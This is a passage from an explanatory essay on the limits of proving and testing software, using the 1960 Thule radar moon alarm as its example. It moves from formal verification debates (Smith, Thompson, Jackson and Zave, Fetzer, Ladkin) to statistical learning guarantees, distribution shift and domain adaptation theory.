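Launch-on-warning meets both conditions, and a billing program meets neither. Like Smith, Thompson rejected simulation as a substitute for actual use, because a simulation repeats the specification's omissions. He concluded that such systems need human supervision, and that nobody should install them where there is no time for it: "Not now, not in five years, not ever." He applied this to nuclear reactor safety systems as well as to missiles.

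Thompson therefore trusted human judgement more than Smith did. He gave part of the reason much later, in *Computational Systems, Responsibility and Moral Sensibility* (Thompson, 2000), where he argued that people accept a judge's decisions partly because the judge takes responsibility for them. He doubted that a machine could learn to take responsibility. In his account, children develop a moral sense by taking part in a community, and adults let them take part because they remember being children themselves. He argued that nobody has comparable grounds for admitting a machine, and that a machine could not learn without being admitted. He wanted ordinary software to be regulated in the way ships and lifts already were.

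### The date of Thompson's article

Smith ended his paper by remarking that "there will always be another moon-rise". This is almost exactly the title of Thompson's article, but neither cites the other, and the copies of the article on Edinburgh University's websites are undated.

Thompson probably wrote the article between 1984 and 1987. He writes in it that both sides had recently installed the medium-range missiles with the eight-minute flight time. The first Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany in late 1983, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to eliminate such missiles in December 1987. The word "recently" suggests the earlier part of that period. Thompson was working on related questions in 1985. He discussed machine responsibility in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Thompson, 1985) at a conference in Los Angeles in August, and Hansard records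 that he met Ministry of Defence officials on 20 December to discuss the missile shield.

The evidence on Smith's side is only slightly better. His lecture notes of May 1984 include the moon, the refrigerator and the objection to simulation, but not the phrase about another moonrise. He may have got the phrase from Thompson during the following year, or Thompson may have taken it from him. A common source is also possible, since the two men belonged to sister organisations and drew on the same examples, including the blackout of 1965, which Smith's notes use for the same purpose as Thompson does.

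### From "may be wrong" to "never reliable"

One part of the argument is purely logical. Proving a theorem does not test the description of the world that the proof assumes, and better methods of proof cannot change this. An engineer could try to derive the description from something more basic, such as the laws of physics and a catalogue of objects in the sky, but the laws and the catalogue would then be the untested premises.

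How often a missing fact matters is an empirical question. Smith conceded that every model differs from the world in indefinitely many ways, and that the model behind the Thule alarm failed because one of those differences was relevant. He expected models to work better in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called "systematic domains", such as warehouse stock or the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport, than in conflicts and negotiations. When he claimed that there was no theory of the link between model and world, he was also describing the state of knowledge in 1985. Even without a general theory, people can check a particular model by measurement, as the astronomers at Millstone could have done for the engineers at Thule. The refrigerator is another reason for caution about broad conclusions, since millions of households own one that works even though perhaps nobody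 can write a complete specification for it.

The premise that the model may be wrong therefore doesn't show that the system will fail, let alone that every such system must. A program can be reliable even if nobody can prove it. Smith mostly kept to the weaker claim that reasoning from partial models cannot be guaranteed to be correct. Thompson went further, but his claims shift. He sometimes argues that no one can build an infallible system and sometimes that no one can build a reliable one, although a system that very rarely makes mistakes could be reliable without being infallible. He also begins by calling a full description of the circumstances impossible in principle, but his first condition requires only that it be extremely difficult, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't justify "not ever".

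Designers do not always need to list every circumstance, because a rule about the right physical quantity can cover an unlimited number of unlisted cases. For example, the frequency changes that ended the moon alarms at Thule would also have rejected an echo from any other object at the moon's distance, including objects that no one at the station had thought of.

Thompson's remark about ambiguous readings supports a stricter result. The Thule radar could show the moon at the same distance as a nearby missile. A program that receives only that distance must respond the same way in both cases, so no rule can get both right, however carefully the designers have listed the possibilities. This impossibility applies only to that set of measurements, and the engineers at Thule avoided it by changing what the radar measured.

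What survives best is an argument about evidence. Borning stated it in this form, saying that he would not try to prove that complex military systems will fail, only that there is considerable doubt whether they can be reliable enough. He also noted that statistical testing takes prohibitively long to show that an error is rare. A simple calculation shows how long. If false launches occur independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

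e^(−rT)

Suppose a government will accept no more than one false launch in 1,000 years, so r is 0.001. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher, it must run the system without a false launch for so long that a system with exactly this rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. T must therefore be about 3,000 years.

Even those years would have to resemble the conditions in which the system matters. Borning observed that routine operation soon reveals a problem like the rising moon, and the Thule alarm probably came in the station's first week of service. The moon rises almost every day, and in 1960 a radar warning had to pass through people before it reached the bombers. Peacetime operation provides far less evidence about faults that appear only when both sides have their forces on high alert, and creating many such alerts to test the system would risk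 starting a war.

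## Replies from verification researchers, and failures of proved software

The best reply to Smith and Thompson is to accept that a proof needs a description of the world, and to make that description one of the proof's premises so that people can check it. Michael Jackson, a British software consultant, and Pamela Zave of AT&T Bell Laboratories developed an influential version of this idea in the 1990s. Zave recalls that they felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood what a requirement was.

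### Domain assumptions, specification and requirement

In their scheme, a requirement R is a condition that the customer wants to be true in the world. The specification S covers only what the machine must do at its boundary with the world, in terms of signals it can receive or send. The domain assumptions W are facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. The engineers have to show that

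W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by deduction, with no further knowledge of the world. Programmers separately prove that their program meets S. W is a written model of the environment and corresponds to E in Wing's notation.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. A visitor inserts a coin and pushes the barrier partway, and the barrier then turns by itself and moves the visitor inside. A computer receives a signal for each coin and each push, but not for each entry, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, but a teacher may pay for a whole class at once, so the requirement is that entries never outnumber coins.

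The computer can't enforce this directly, because it can neither detect entries nor make people pay. The turnstile's construction supplies the missing facts. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so there are never more entries than pushes. Nobody can push a locked barrier, so the computer can prevent pushes by locking it. It then has to ensure only that pushes never exceed coins, which gives

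entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

The first inequality comes from W and the second from S. When pushes equal coins, the computer must lock the barrier before anyone can push again. Hydraulic damping leaves at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push, so the computer has up to 760 milliseconds. Jackson and Zave recommend waiting for part of that time before locking, since another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary.

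People can check each assumption by watching the turnstile. Two pushes in a row, or a visitor jumping over the barrier, would refute the claim that pushes and entries alternate. Jackson and Zave had no information about how the turnstile reacts to two lock signals in a row, so they left that out of W and, in S, required the computer to alternate between locking and unlocking.

### The moon as a false assumption

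The scheme also fits the alarm at Thule. R is the requirement that the alarm rings only for missiles, and S is the rule that it rings only when a series of echoes, each timed from the most recent pulse, gives the distances of an object on a missile's path. W must then include the assumptions that every echo comes from within the radar's intended range of 4,800 kilometres and that any object within that range on such a path is a missile.

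Suppose the alarm rings. By S, the measured distances fit a missile's path. By W, every echo comes from within range, so each one returned before the radar sent another pulse, and the measured distances are the true ones. The object is within range and on a missile's path, so it is a missile. The deduction is valid, and a program could meet S. But the moon returns echoes from beyond 4,800 kilometres, so W is false and the alarm can ring at moonrise.

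Writing the assumption down would still have been useful, since the astronomers at Millstone could have refuted it from their own records. Attempting the proof would also have exposed the assumption, because nobody can derive the true distance from the measured one without it. This works only if the engineers distinguish the two distances. If they had used "distance" for whatever number the radar produced, the proof would have seemed complete without the assumption.

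Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, tries to prevent such slips by asking engineers to write, for each basic term, a rule for recognising the thing in the world. He gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which happened partly because a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing through the electromagnet that moved the valve, and the designers had treated this as the valve's position.

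An aircraft accident shows the same pattern as the moon example. In lecture slides, the computer scientist Daniel Jackson (2008) applies the scheme to an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The software was required to disable reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, if and only if the plane was in the air. In the slides' simplified version, the software disabled it whenever the wheels sent no pulses, on the assumption that a plane without wheel pulses is airborne. The requirement follows from that assumption and the software's behaviour. But the runway at Warsaw was wet, and wheels can slide over water without turning properly.

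In *The meaning of requirements*, Michael Jackson accepts that any general statement about the world may have an unlimited number of exceptions, and he does not claim that engineers can make W complete. In *What can we expect from program verification?* (2006), he suggests dividing the problem. The part of a lift's software that handles passenger journeys can assume that the car moves when the motor is switched on. A separate safety part must assume that the motor may burn out, the cable may snap or a floor sensor may stick. Each part has its own W, and the two would contradict each other in a single proof. Jackson adds that the equipment might fail in an unlimited number of ways. This is close to Smith's premise, but Jackson concludes from it that engineers should use proof tools on their descriptions of the world as well as on their programs.

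### The dispute over Fetzer's article

Another attack on verification, *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, concerned the computer itself. The philosopher James Fetzer published it in the *Communications of the ACM* in September 1988. He distinguished an algorithm, which is an abstract procedure, from a program running on a machine, which causes physical events. Mathematicians can prove facts about abstract objects, he argued, but people can learn how physical things behave only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that no proof can guarantee what a running program will do. The proof about the missile alarm's counter, for example, assumes that the chip adds one when the program instructs it to.

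De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had already attacked verification on sociological grounds in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that proofs about programs would never play the part that proofs play in mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a proof because their colleagues read it and look for mistakes, but few people would want to read a long, boring proof about a program. Fetzer rejected this reason, since a proof can be valid even if nobody reads it, but he agreed that verification could not achieve its aim.

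In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten researchers (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and criticised the magazine for printing it. They said that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, because he cited nobody who claimed that a proof could absolutely guarantee how a program would run on real hardware. They also complained that he seemed unaware of proofs about compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer replied that these systems were physical things too. He denied having called verification useless, and said he objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee a program's performance. The magazine's editor, Peter Denning, answered that four computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had been revised four times.

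Fetzer's evidence that anyone held the view he attacked came mainly from Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification. Hoare wrote in 1969 that people could in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text alone, by deduction. He later made the equally bold claim that computers are mathematical machines and programs are mathematical expressions. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out in 1990 that Fetzer quoted this later claim but left out the admission that followed it, that all the evidence was against it. The charge that Fetzer attacked a straw man was therefore partly fair, although Hoare's bolder sentences could easily be read as Fetzer read them.

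In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise thought that both sides had blurred the difference between a mathematical model and the thing it describes, a mistake he called the Fallacy of Identification. Mathematics usually can't prove that a model fits the world, but the same is true of all applied mathematics, and people still use it to predict orbits. When Barwise quoted Hoare's 1969 sentence about the consequences of executing a program, he left out the phrase "in any given environment". Dudley pointed this out, and Barwise replied that "environment" was ambiguous. It could mean the physical surroundings, in which case Fetzer was right, or a mathematical description of them, in which case proof was possible but only as useful as the description was accurate.

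Barwise also separated two questions that the dispute had conflated. The first is whether a program carries out its algorithm, which depends on a model of the computer. He thought such models were unusually reliable because people understand how computers work. The second is whether the whole system does its job in the world, which also requires a model of its surroundings and users. He considered the second question far harder because a good model might have to include what users believe and want. He mentioned air traffic control and the Strategic Defense Initiative as cases where unexpected events were a constant danger.

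John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, made a similar distinction in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft of September 1989. He imagined a program that gives landing instructions to pilots. Whether it gives the right instruction for each input is a mathematical question, but safe landings also depend on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots, sound aircraft and the absence of any aircraft that isn't using the system. A proof can cover safe landings if it includes a theory of all these things, but an aircraft that ignored the system would make that theory false, as the moon did at Thule.

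Fetzer was right that proofs about running programs are not certain, but this matters less than it seems, because engineers design a chip to match its description and can test it thoroughly before anyone relies on it. They have no such control over what rises above the horizon, so Smith's objection holds even if the computer works perfectly. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter, later came close to Smith's position. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that unsafe requirements lie behind virtually all accidents involving software.

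### Ladkin's answer to Smith

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studied aircraft accidents, wrote the most direct reply to Smith. *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996) argues that Smith used the word "model" for two things. A scale model of a plane in a wind tunnel is a separate object that resembles the plane in some ways and differs in others. Counting five oranges in a bowl picks out one fact about the oranges and leaves others aside, without creating a second object. Smith had claimed that every abstraction does some violence to its subject, but Ladkin answers that "my jacket is red" is no less true for leaving out the jacket's size and pockets.

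He then adapts an argument that Bishop Berkeley used against John Locke. Locke was understood to hold that people perceive only the ideas that outside objects cause in their minds. Berkeley objected that nobody could then know whether the ideas resembled the objects. Similarly, if engineers could reach the world only through models, they could never tell whether a model fitted it. They can sometimes tell, so they must have some other access to the world, and they could use it to describe the world directly in the specification.

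Ladkin also shows how to allow for parts that no proof can cover. If a program should achieve P, the engineers can specify that either the hardware has failed or P is true. If P is false, they know to call a hardware engineer and not a programmer. For systems with human operators, they can prove that the system behaves properly if the operators follow their instructions. Ladkin had already written part of the A320's crew operating manual in formal language. He argues that with these methods some systems can have complete proofs, especially those whose task is purely mathematical.

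This refutes the claim that no system can ever be proved to do what people want. But Ladkin agrees that requirements are the logical weak point, and he lists the missile warning system among the cases where nobody can establish precisely that the system matches its users' intentions.

His jacket example also suggests why the warning system is different. "My jacket is red" stays true if the description leaves out the pockets, but "every echo comes from within range" is a claim about all echoes, so one omitted source can make it false. The designers of an alarm that should ring only for missiles need a claim of this kind, because they must rule out everything else. Berkeley's argument shows that engineers can compare a description with the world, but not that they have looked at every part of the world that matters.

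The technique used for hardware has a similar limit. The engineers at Thule could have specified that either the radar had received an echo from something beyond its range or the alarm was correct. The system would have met this specification on the night of the moonrise. The specification would have helped them find the fault afterwards, but NORAD could not have used it to learn whether missiles were coming.

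### Where errors remained after proof

Tests of proved programs give some idea of how much these arguments matter in practice. The most informative test involved compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor. One compiler, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. A difference meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown errors in these compilers.

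The errors found in CompCert were outside the part that the proof covered. Some were in an early stage of translation that its developers had not yet proved. Another arose because the proof's description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The number had to fit in 16 bits, so it could not be lower than −32,768, but CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction. The team spent about six years of processor time on the search, and in CompCert's proved middle stages they found none of the kind of error that they had found in every other compiler.

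Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked at larger systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent even when messages arrive late or a machine stops. The team reviewed and tested three such systems that had machine-checked proofs and found 16 errors, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connected the proved part to the network and the operating system, three in the specifications, and two in the tools that checked the proofs. They found none in the protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate, although protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

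The compiler study is better evidence that proof prevents errors, because the team ran the same tests on compilers without proofs. Fonseca and colleagues had no comparable unproved systems, so their results show where the errors were but not how many the proofs prevented.

A proof can rest on a false assumption, but it can also establish too little. When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved that this exchange kept the key secret. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device install the same key again. This reset a counter that should never repeat while the key was in use, which made some of the encrypted traffic readable. The attacker never learned the key, so the theorem remained true. But the proof had not modelled when a device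 should install the key, and keeping the key secret was not enough to give users the privacy they wanted.

In his slides, Daniel Jackson cites an estimate by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie that faulty code accounted for only 3 per cent of deaths in software-related accidents. Jackson adds that most of the problems lay in the interaction between people and computers. The figure is a poor measure of the value of proving a compiler correct, however, because most software errors don't kill anyone.

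The developers of CompCert and the Wi-Fi software could correct their mistakes because processors and communication standards have written definitions to compare a model with. A missile warning system needs assumptions about everything that might return an echo, and no manual contains a complete list.

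## What a test score guarantees, and what happens when the data change

A warning system that learns from recordings seems to need no list of everything that might return an echo. The year before Smith's paper, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant claimed a similar advantage for learning in general. His *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) gave a mathematical account of what a program can learn from examples, and he remarked at the end that "descriptions of all possible worlds are not necessary". Thompson, by contrast, argued that a program could judge reliably only if its designers had described all the relevant circumstances in advance. Valiant could do without that description because his guarantee depends on a different condition.

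### One distribution for training and use

In Valiant's account, a program learns a concept such as "elephant" from random examples, drawn from a distribution D that gives the frequency of each kind of elephant in nature. The program can also ask an expert about cases it chooses. Within a feasible number of steps, it must produce a rule that accepts only elephants. The rule may reject some elephants, as long as they make up a small fraction of D. The program may fail to produce such a rule if its sample is very misleading, but this must be rare. Computer scientists now call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, usually in a version that also lets the rule accept some things that aren't elephants.

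The guarantee must hold for every possible D, so nobody needs to know whether small elephants are common. But the same D has to produce the examples and determine how much each mistake counts. Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles. If there are five kinds of marble, his formula shows that

2 × 100 × (5 + ln 100) ≈ 1,921

draws are enough. With a probability of more than 99 per cent, the kinds missing from the sample then make up no more than 1 per cent of the urn, whatever the proportions. These draws give no information about a second urn, where a kind that is rare or absent in the first might be the most common.

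Kearns, Li and colleagues, in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, assume nothing about the distribution "except that it is time-invariant". In their example, a program learns to recognise lions from yes-or-no attributes such as "has claws" and "is wild". It starts with a rule that requires every attribute and its opposite, then deletes each requirement that a lion in the sample fails to meet. Kearns and colleagues suppose that few lions can walk on two legs, but that almost all circus lions can. A sample might by chance contain only lions that walk on two legs, but this becomes less likely as the sample grows. If every example comes from a circus, however, the rule will require lions to live in one, and a larger sample from the same circus will not correct the error.

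The usual form of this condition is the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption, that one unchanging distribution produces the training, test and later data, and that each example is an independent draw from it. Ben-David (2012) introduces it in his lecture slides, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, as the formal version of assuming that "the learning environment is unchanged". It therefore has the same role as E, the description of the environment, in Wing's notation for proofs. The engineers at Thule assumed something about which objects were in the sky, whereas someone who trains an alarm on recordings assumes that the sky will keep producing the same mixture of tracks as it did during the recording.

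As Valiant claimed, this removes the need for a list. He also wrote that a rule's behaviour on "unnatural inputs" is irrelevant. In his framework an input is natural only if D produces it, so even an ordinary object like the moon counts as unnatural if the recorder ran only while the moon was below the horizon.

### A certificate from 10,000 examples

Engineers can turn a test score into a guarantee with an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let p be the classifier's true error rate, the probability that it makes a mistake on a new draw from the test distribution. The engineers run it on n test examples that had no part in its training, and measure an error rate p̂. For any margin t,

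P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

To prove this, let K be the number of mistakes minus the expected number, np, and let s be any positive number. Because the examples are independent, the average value of e^(sK) is a product of n averages, one per example. Hoeffding showed that each of these is at most e^(s²/8), so the product is at most e^(ns²/8). The measured rate exceeds p by t or more only if e^(sK) is at least e^(snt). The probability that a positive quantity reaches c times its average is at most 1/c, so the probability of exceeding p by t or more is at most e^(ns²/8 − snt). This bound is smallest when s = 4t, which gives e^(−2nt²). The same bound holds for a measured rate that is too low by t or more, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

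For 95 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.05. With 10,000 examples, this gives

t = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136

The true error therefore lies within 1.4 percentage points of the measured error. A classifier that makes 290 mistakes in 10,000 tests has a measured error of 2.9 per cent, so its true error is between about 1.5 and 4.3 per cent. This bound requires no knowledge of how the classifier works, and it holds equally whether the classifier has two weights or a billion. Halving the margin takes four times as many test examples.

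The proof assumes that the test examples are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. Suppose the 10,000 tracks come from only 50 nights, and the weather each night makes the classifier right about all of that night's tracks or wrong about all of them. The engineers then have 50 independent examples, and the margin grows to 19 points.

The inequality applies to the error rate p on the distribution that produced the test set. The engineers must assume that the distribution stays the same to conclude that p is also the error rate in service. Testing more examples from the old distribution does not support that assumption. Conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, relies on a slightly weaker version of the same assumption.

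### Which part of the distribution changes

Let x be the input and y the right answer. The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of the two, and there are two ways to split it:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of answer y given input x, and p(x | y) is the probability of input x given answer y.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a learned alarm receives a reading of the aurora along with each radar track. When the sun becomes more active, more tracks arrive during an aurora. But a track of a given shape with a given aurora reading is as likely to come from a missile as before.

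In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. The alarm described earlier caught 98 of the 100 missiles in its test set and rang for 18 of the 900 harmless objects, so 84 per cent of its alarms were real. Suppose that in service only one object in 10,000 is a missile, but missiles and harmless objects look the same as they did in the test. Among a million objects, the alarm will catch 98 missiles and ring for 19,998 harmless objects, so fewer than one alarm in 200 will be real. The overall error rate won't reveal this change, because the alarm is wrong about 2 per cent of each class and so its overall error rate stays at 2 per cent.

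In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. An opponent might introduce a missile that flies as low and as slowly as an aircraft, so a kind of track that used to be harmless may now belong to a missile. The old labels were correct when assigned, but they are no longer a reliable guide for labeling new tracks.

The kind of shift can depend on the sensor. If the Thule radar had measured true distances, the moon would have appeared as a new input at 384,400 kilometres, which is a change in p(x). But the radar could show the moon at 400 kilometres, where a missile might also appear. Moonrise could therefore change the right answer for a familiar set of numbers from the radar, which is concept shift.

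### Reweighting the examples

Engineers can correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to examples that are more common in use than in training. The standard source is Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The weight for an input is its probability in use divided by its probability in training:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

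Multiplying an error by this weight cancels the training probability and puts the probability in use in its place.

Suppose the alarm misclassifies 1 per cent of tracks on clear nights and 20 per cent during an aurora. Aurora tracks make up a tenth of the test set but half of the tracks in use.

| | Clear | Aurora | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tracks | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Mistakes | 90 | 200 | 290 |
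| Weight | 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | |
| Weighted mistakes | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

The unweighted error is 2.9 per cent. The weighted error, which is the error in use, is 10.5 per cent (half of 1 per cent plus half of 20 per cent). This is far outside the range of 1.5 to 4.3 per cent from Hoeffding's inequality, even though the range was calculated correctly. The engineers needed no new labels to find the weighted error, only the frequency of auroras.

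Weights can also change which rule a training algorithm chooses. Suppose another rule has an error of 4 per cent on clear nights and 8 per cent during an aurora. Its error on the training mixture is 4.4 per cent, so ordinary training would choose the original rule. But its error in use is 6 per cent, so weighted training would choose the new rule. If some available rule were the best in both conditions, ordinary training would eventually find it without weights. Shimodaira's method therefore matters most when the available rules are too simple to fit every condition.

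With realistic inputs, finding the weights is the hard part, because engineers can't count how often each possible track occurs. According to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), the dominant approach is to estimate the ratio directly instead of estimating the two distributions and dividing. But *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) reports that the standard method performs poorly unless the estimated ratio improves with more data almost as fast as an estimate of a few fixed numbers would.

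Large weights also make the result less certain. In the example, a general form of Hoeffding's inequality gives the weighted error a margin of 2.3 points instead of 1.4. If only 10 of the 10,000 test tracks came from aurora nights, each would need a weight of 500, and the margin would be about 21 points.

If none of them did, the weight would be 0.5 divided by zero, and there would be no example to apply it to. Weighting therefore works only if every input that can occur in use can also occur in training.

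A recorder that ran only while the moon was down would break this rule. Suppose echoes from the moon make up a tenth of the tracks in service, and the alarm's error on all other tracks is 1 per cent. The total error is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × e

where e is the error on moon echoes. Since e could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the total could be anything from 0.9 to 10.9 per cent. A sample of unlabelled tracks from service might reveal that a tenth of them are unlike any in the recordings, but it would not reveal e. For that, somebody has to find out what the new echoes are.

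### A bound with a term that needs new labels

Engineers often have labelled examples from one distribution, the source, and only unlabelled inputs from the one where they will use the classifier, the target. Computer scientists call the problem of training for the target domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter that a company trains on its current users' mail and then gives to a new user. They prove that, for every classifier h in a given class,

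target error of h ≤ source error of h + d/2 + λ

Two classifiers from the class may disagree on a different share of source inputs than of target inputs. The distance d is twice the largest difference between these two shares, over all pairs of classifiers in the class. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves.

Let h\* be this best joint classifier. If h makes a mistake on a target input, either h\* makes the same mistake or the two disagree. The rate at which h and h\* disagree on target inputs is at most d/2 higher than the rate on source inputs. When they disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h\*, plus d/2, plus the source errors of h and h\*. The source and target errors of h\* add up to λ, so this bound equals the source error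 of h plus d/2 plus λ.

Engineers can measure the source error on a labelled test set. They can estimate the distance d without target labels by training another classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The more mistakes the best such classifier makes, the smaller d is. The estimate needs its own margin, which depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For a rule with two weights, like the Perceptron in the earlier example, the VC dimension is 2. With 10,000 unlabelled tracks from each distribution and 95 per cent confidence, the formula of Ben-David and colleagues gives a margin of about 26 percentage points. The bound shows what the error depends on, but it is too loose to certify an alarm, and the losses measured on new data can be far smaller.

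In general, nobody can estimate λ without target labels. For spam it is probably small, because people mostly agree about which messages are spam, but the company has to know this from a source other than the unlabeled messages. At Thule, λ could have been large. The moon could produce the same numbers as a missile, in which case no single rule could do well both when the moon was up and when it was down.

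### Two worlds with the same data

A small distance between the distributions and a small λ are together enough for learning to succeed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that with only one of them, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed, however large the samples. This is true even under covariate shift, where the right answer for each input stays the same.

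The paper's construction for a small distance alternates whole numbers between the two distributions. In radar terms, suppose the recorded echoes all have odd strengths and the echoes in service all have even ones. Each classifier in the class gives one answer below some cutoff and the other above it. Any range of strengths contains almost the same share of the recorded echoes as of the echoes in service, so the two distributions are very close by the measure d.

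All the recorded echoes are harmless. In one possible world, the even echoes are harmless too, and in another they all come from missiles. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no strength occurs in both training and use, so the right answer for a given strength can't have changed. The algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it gives the same answers. Each answer it gives for an even echo is right in one world and wrong in the other, just as any answer for the moon and a missile at the same apparent distance is wrong for one of them. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100 per cent, and in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time.

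The same paper shows how badly reweighting can go wrong. Suppose echo strength now runs from 0 to 1, and the classifier must answer "missile" below some cutoff and "harmless" above it. In training, all strengths are equally common. Echoes between 0.7 and 0.9 are harmless, and all others come from missiles. Ordinary training chooses a cutoff of 0.7, which is wrong only about the tenth of echoes above 0.9, while a cutoff of 1 is wrong about the fifth between 0.7 and 0.9. In service, only echoes above 0.9 occur. If they still come from missiles, the cutoff of 0.7 is always wrong, whereas weighted training chooses a cutoff of 1 and is always right. But if the echoes in service are harmless, weighted training still chooses a cutoff of 1 and is always wrong, while the cutoff of 0.7 is always right.

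The labelled recordings and the unlabelled echoes from service are the same in both cases, so the engineers could not tell which case they were in. Someone could still object that weighting was never meant for the second case, where the right answers have changed. Ben-David and colleagues address this by placing alternating points in the top tenth, so that both cases satisfy covariate shift. They can also make λ as small as they like by narrowing the strips at the top, which proves the other half of their result.

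Real echoes are unlikely to alternate like this, and the paper accepts that people, animals and machines often adapt to new surroundings successfully, but it shows that these conditions alone cannot guarantee success. It also notes that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input rarely occurs in both samples, so almost any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner prove that even under stronger conditions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

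A popular way to reduce the distance is to train a neural network to describe source and target inputs by features that look alike in both. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a simple counterexample in which the features match and the source error is low, but the classifier fails on the target. For instance, a network could make two sets of tracks look alike by giving the missiles in one the same features as the birds in the other.

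A few labelled examples from the target can help where unlabelled inputs can't. *A theory of learning from different domains* also covers training to minimize a weighted average of source and target error. The best weight for the target examples depends on how many there are and how far apart the two distributions are. In an experiment on classifying opinions as positive or negative, an intermediate weight gave better results than using either kind of data alone or weighting all examples equally. However, this method couldn't prepare a missile alarm for a first real attack, because it would have no labelled examples of one until the attack was under way.

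### When the change has a limit

Theorists can still prove useful results if they assume the change is not too large. For example, if at least 99 per cent of the tracks in service come from the old distribution, the error rate can rise by at most one percentage point, whatever the other tracks are.

Other guarantees hold only if the data shift by no more than a set amount. One measure of that shift is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) extends a guarantee for a trained control system to every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the training distribution. Someone has to choose that distance, and a realistic change can require a very large one. Suppose again that a tenth of the echoes in service come from the moon, and that the radar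 measures true distances. The moon is at least 379,600 kilometres beyond anything the radar was built to detect, so the average shift is at least 37,960 kilometres. A limit large enough to include this change would also include far worse ones.

Such guarantees can also require enormous amounts of data, because engineers know the training distribution only through a sample. According to *Concave Certificates* (2026), with N examples of n numbers each, the Wasserstein distance that the guarantee must allow for shrinks only as N^(−1/n) when n is large. For inputs of 20 numbers, halving that distance would take about a million times as many examples, while halving the margin in Hoeffding's inequality takes only four times as many.

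*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) also proves that a small overall change can hide a large change in rare events. Suppose a system scores the harm in each case, and a safety team wants to know the score that only one case in a million exceeds. In the proof, moving two cases in every million to a much higher score raises that threshold by at least 10 units, yet the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is less than 0.00005 units. A team that monitored only this distance would probably miss the change. A limit on the average change is therefore weak protection against a rare event such as a false launch.

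Another approach places no limit on the change but allows the algorithm to reject the new inputs. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced a framework in which the algorithm receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs from where the classifier will be used. It either rejects the whole batch or accepts it and supplies a classifier. If it accepts, the classifier's error on inputs like those in the batch must be low. The algorithm must accept when the input distribution has not changed, so it cannot reject everything. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends such guarantees to some neural networks, using about as much computation as ordinary learning when the training inputs are bounded.

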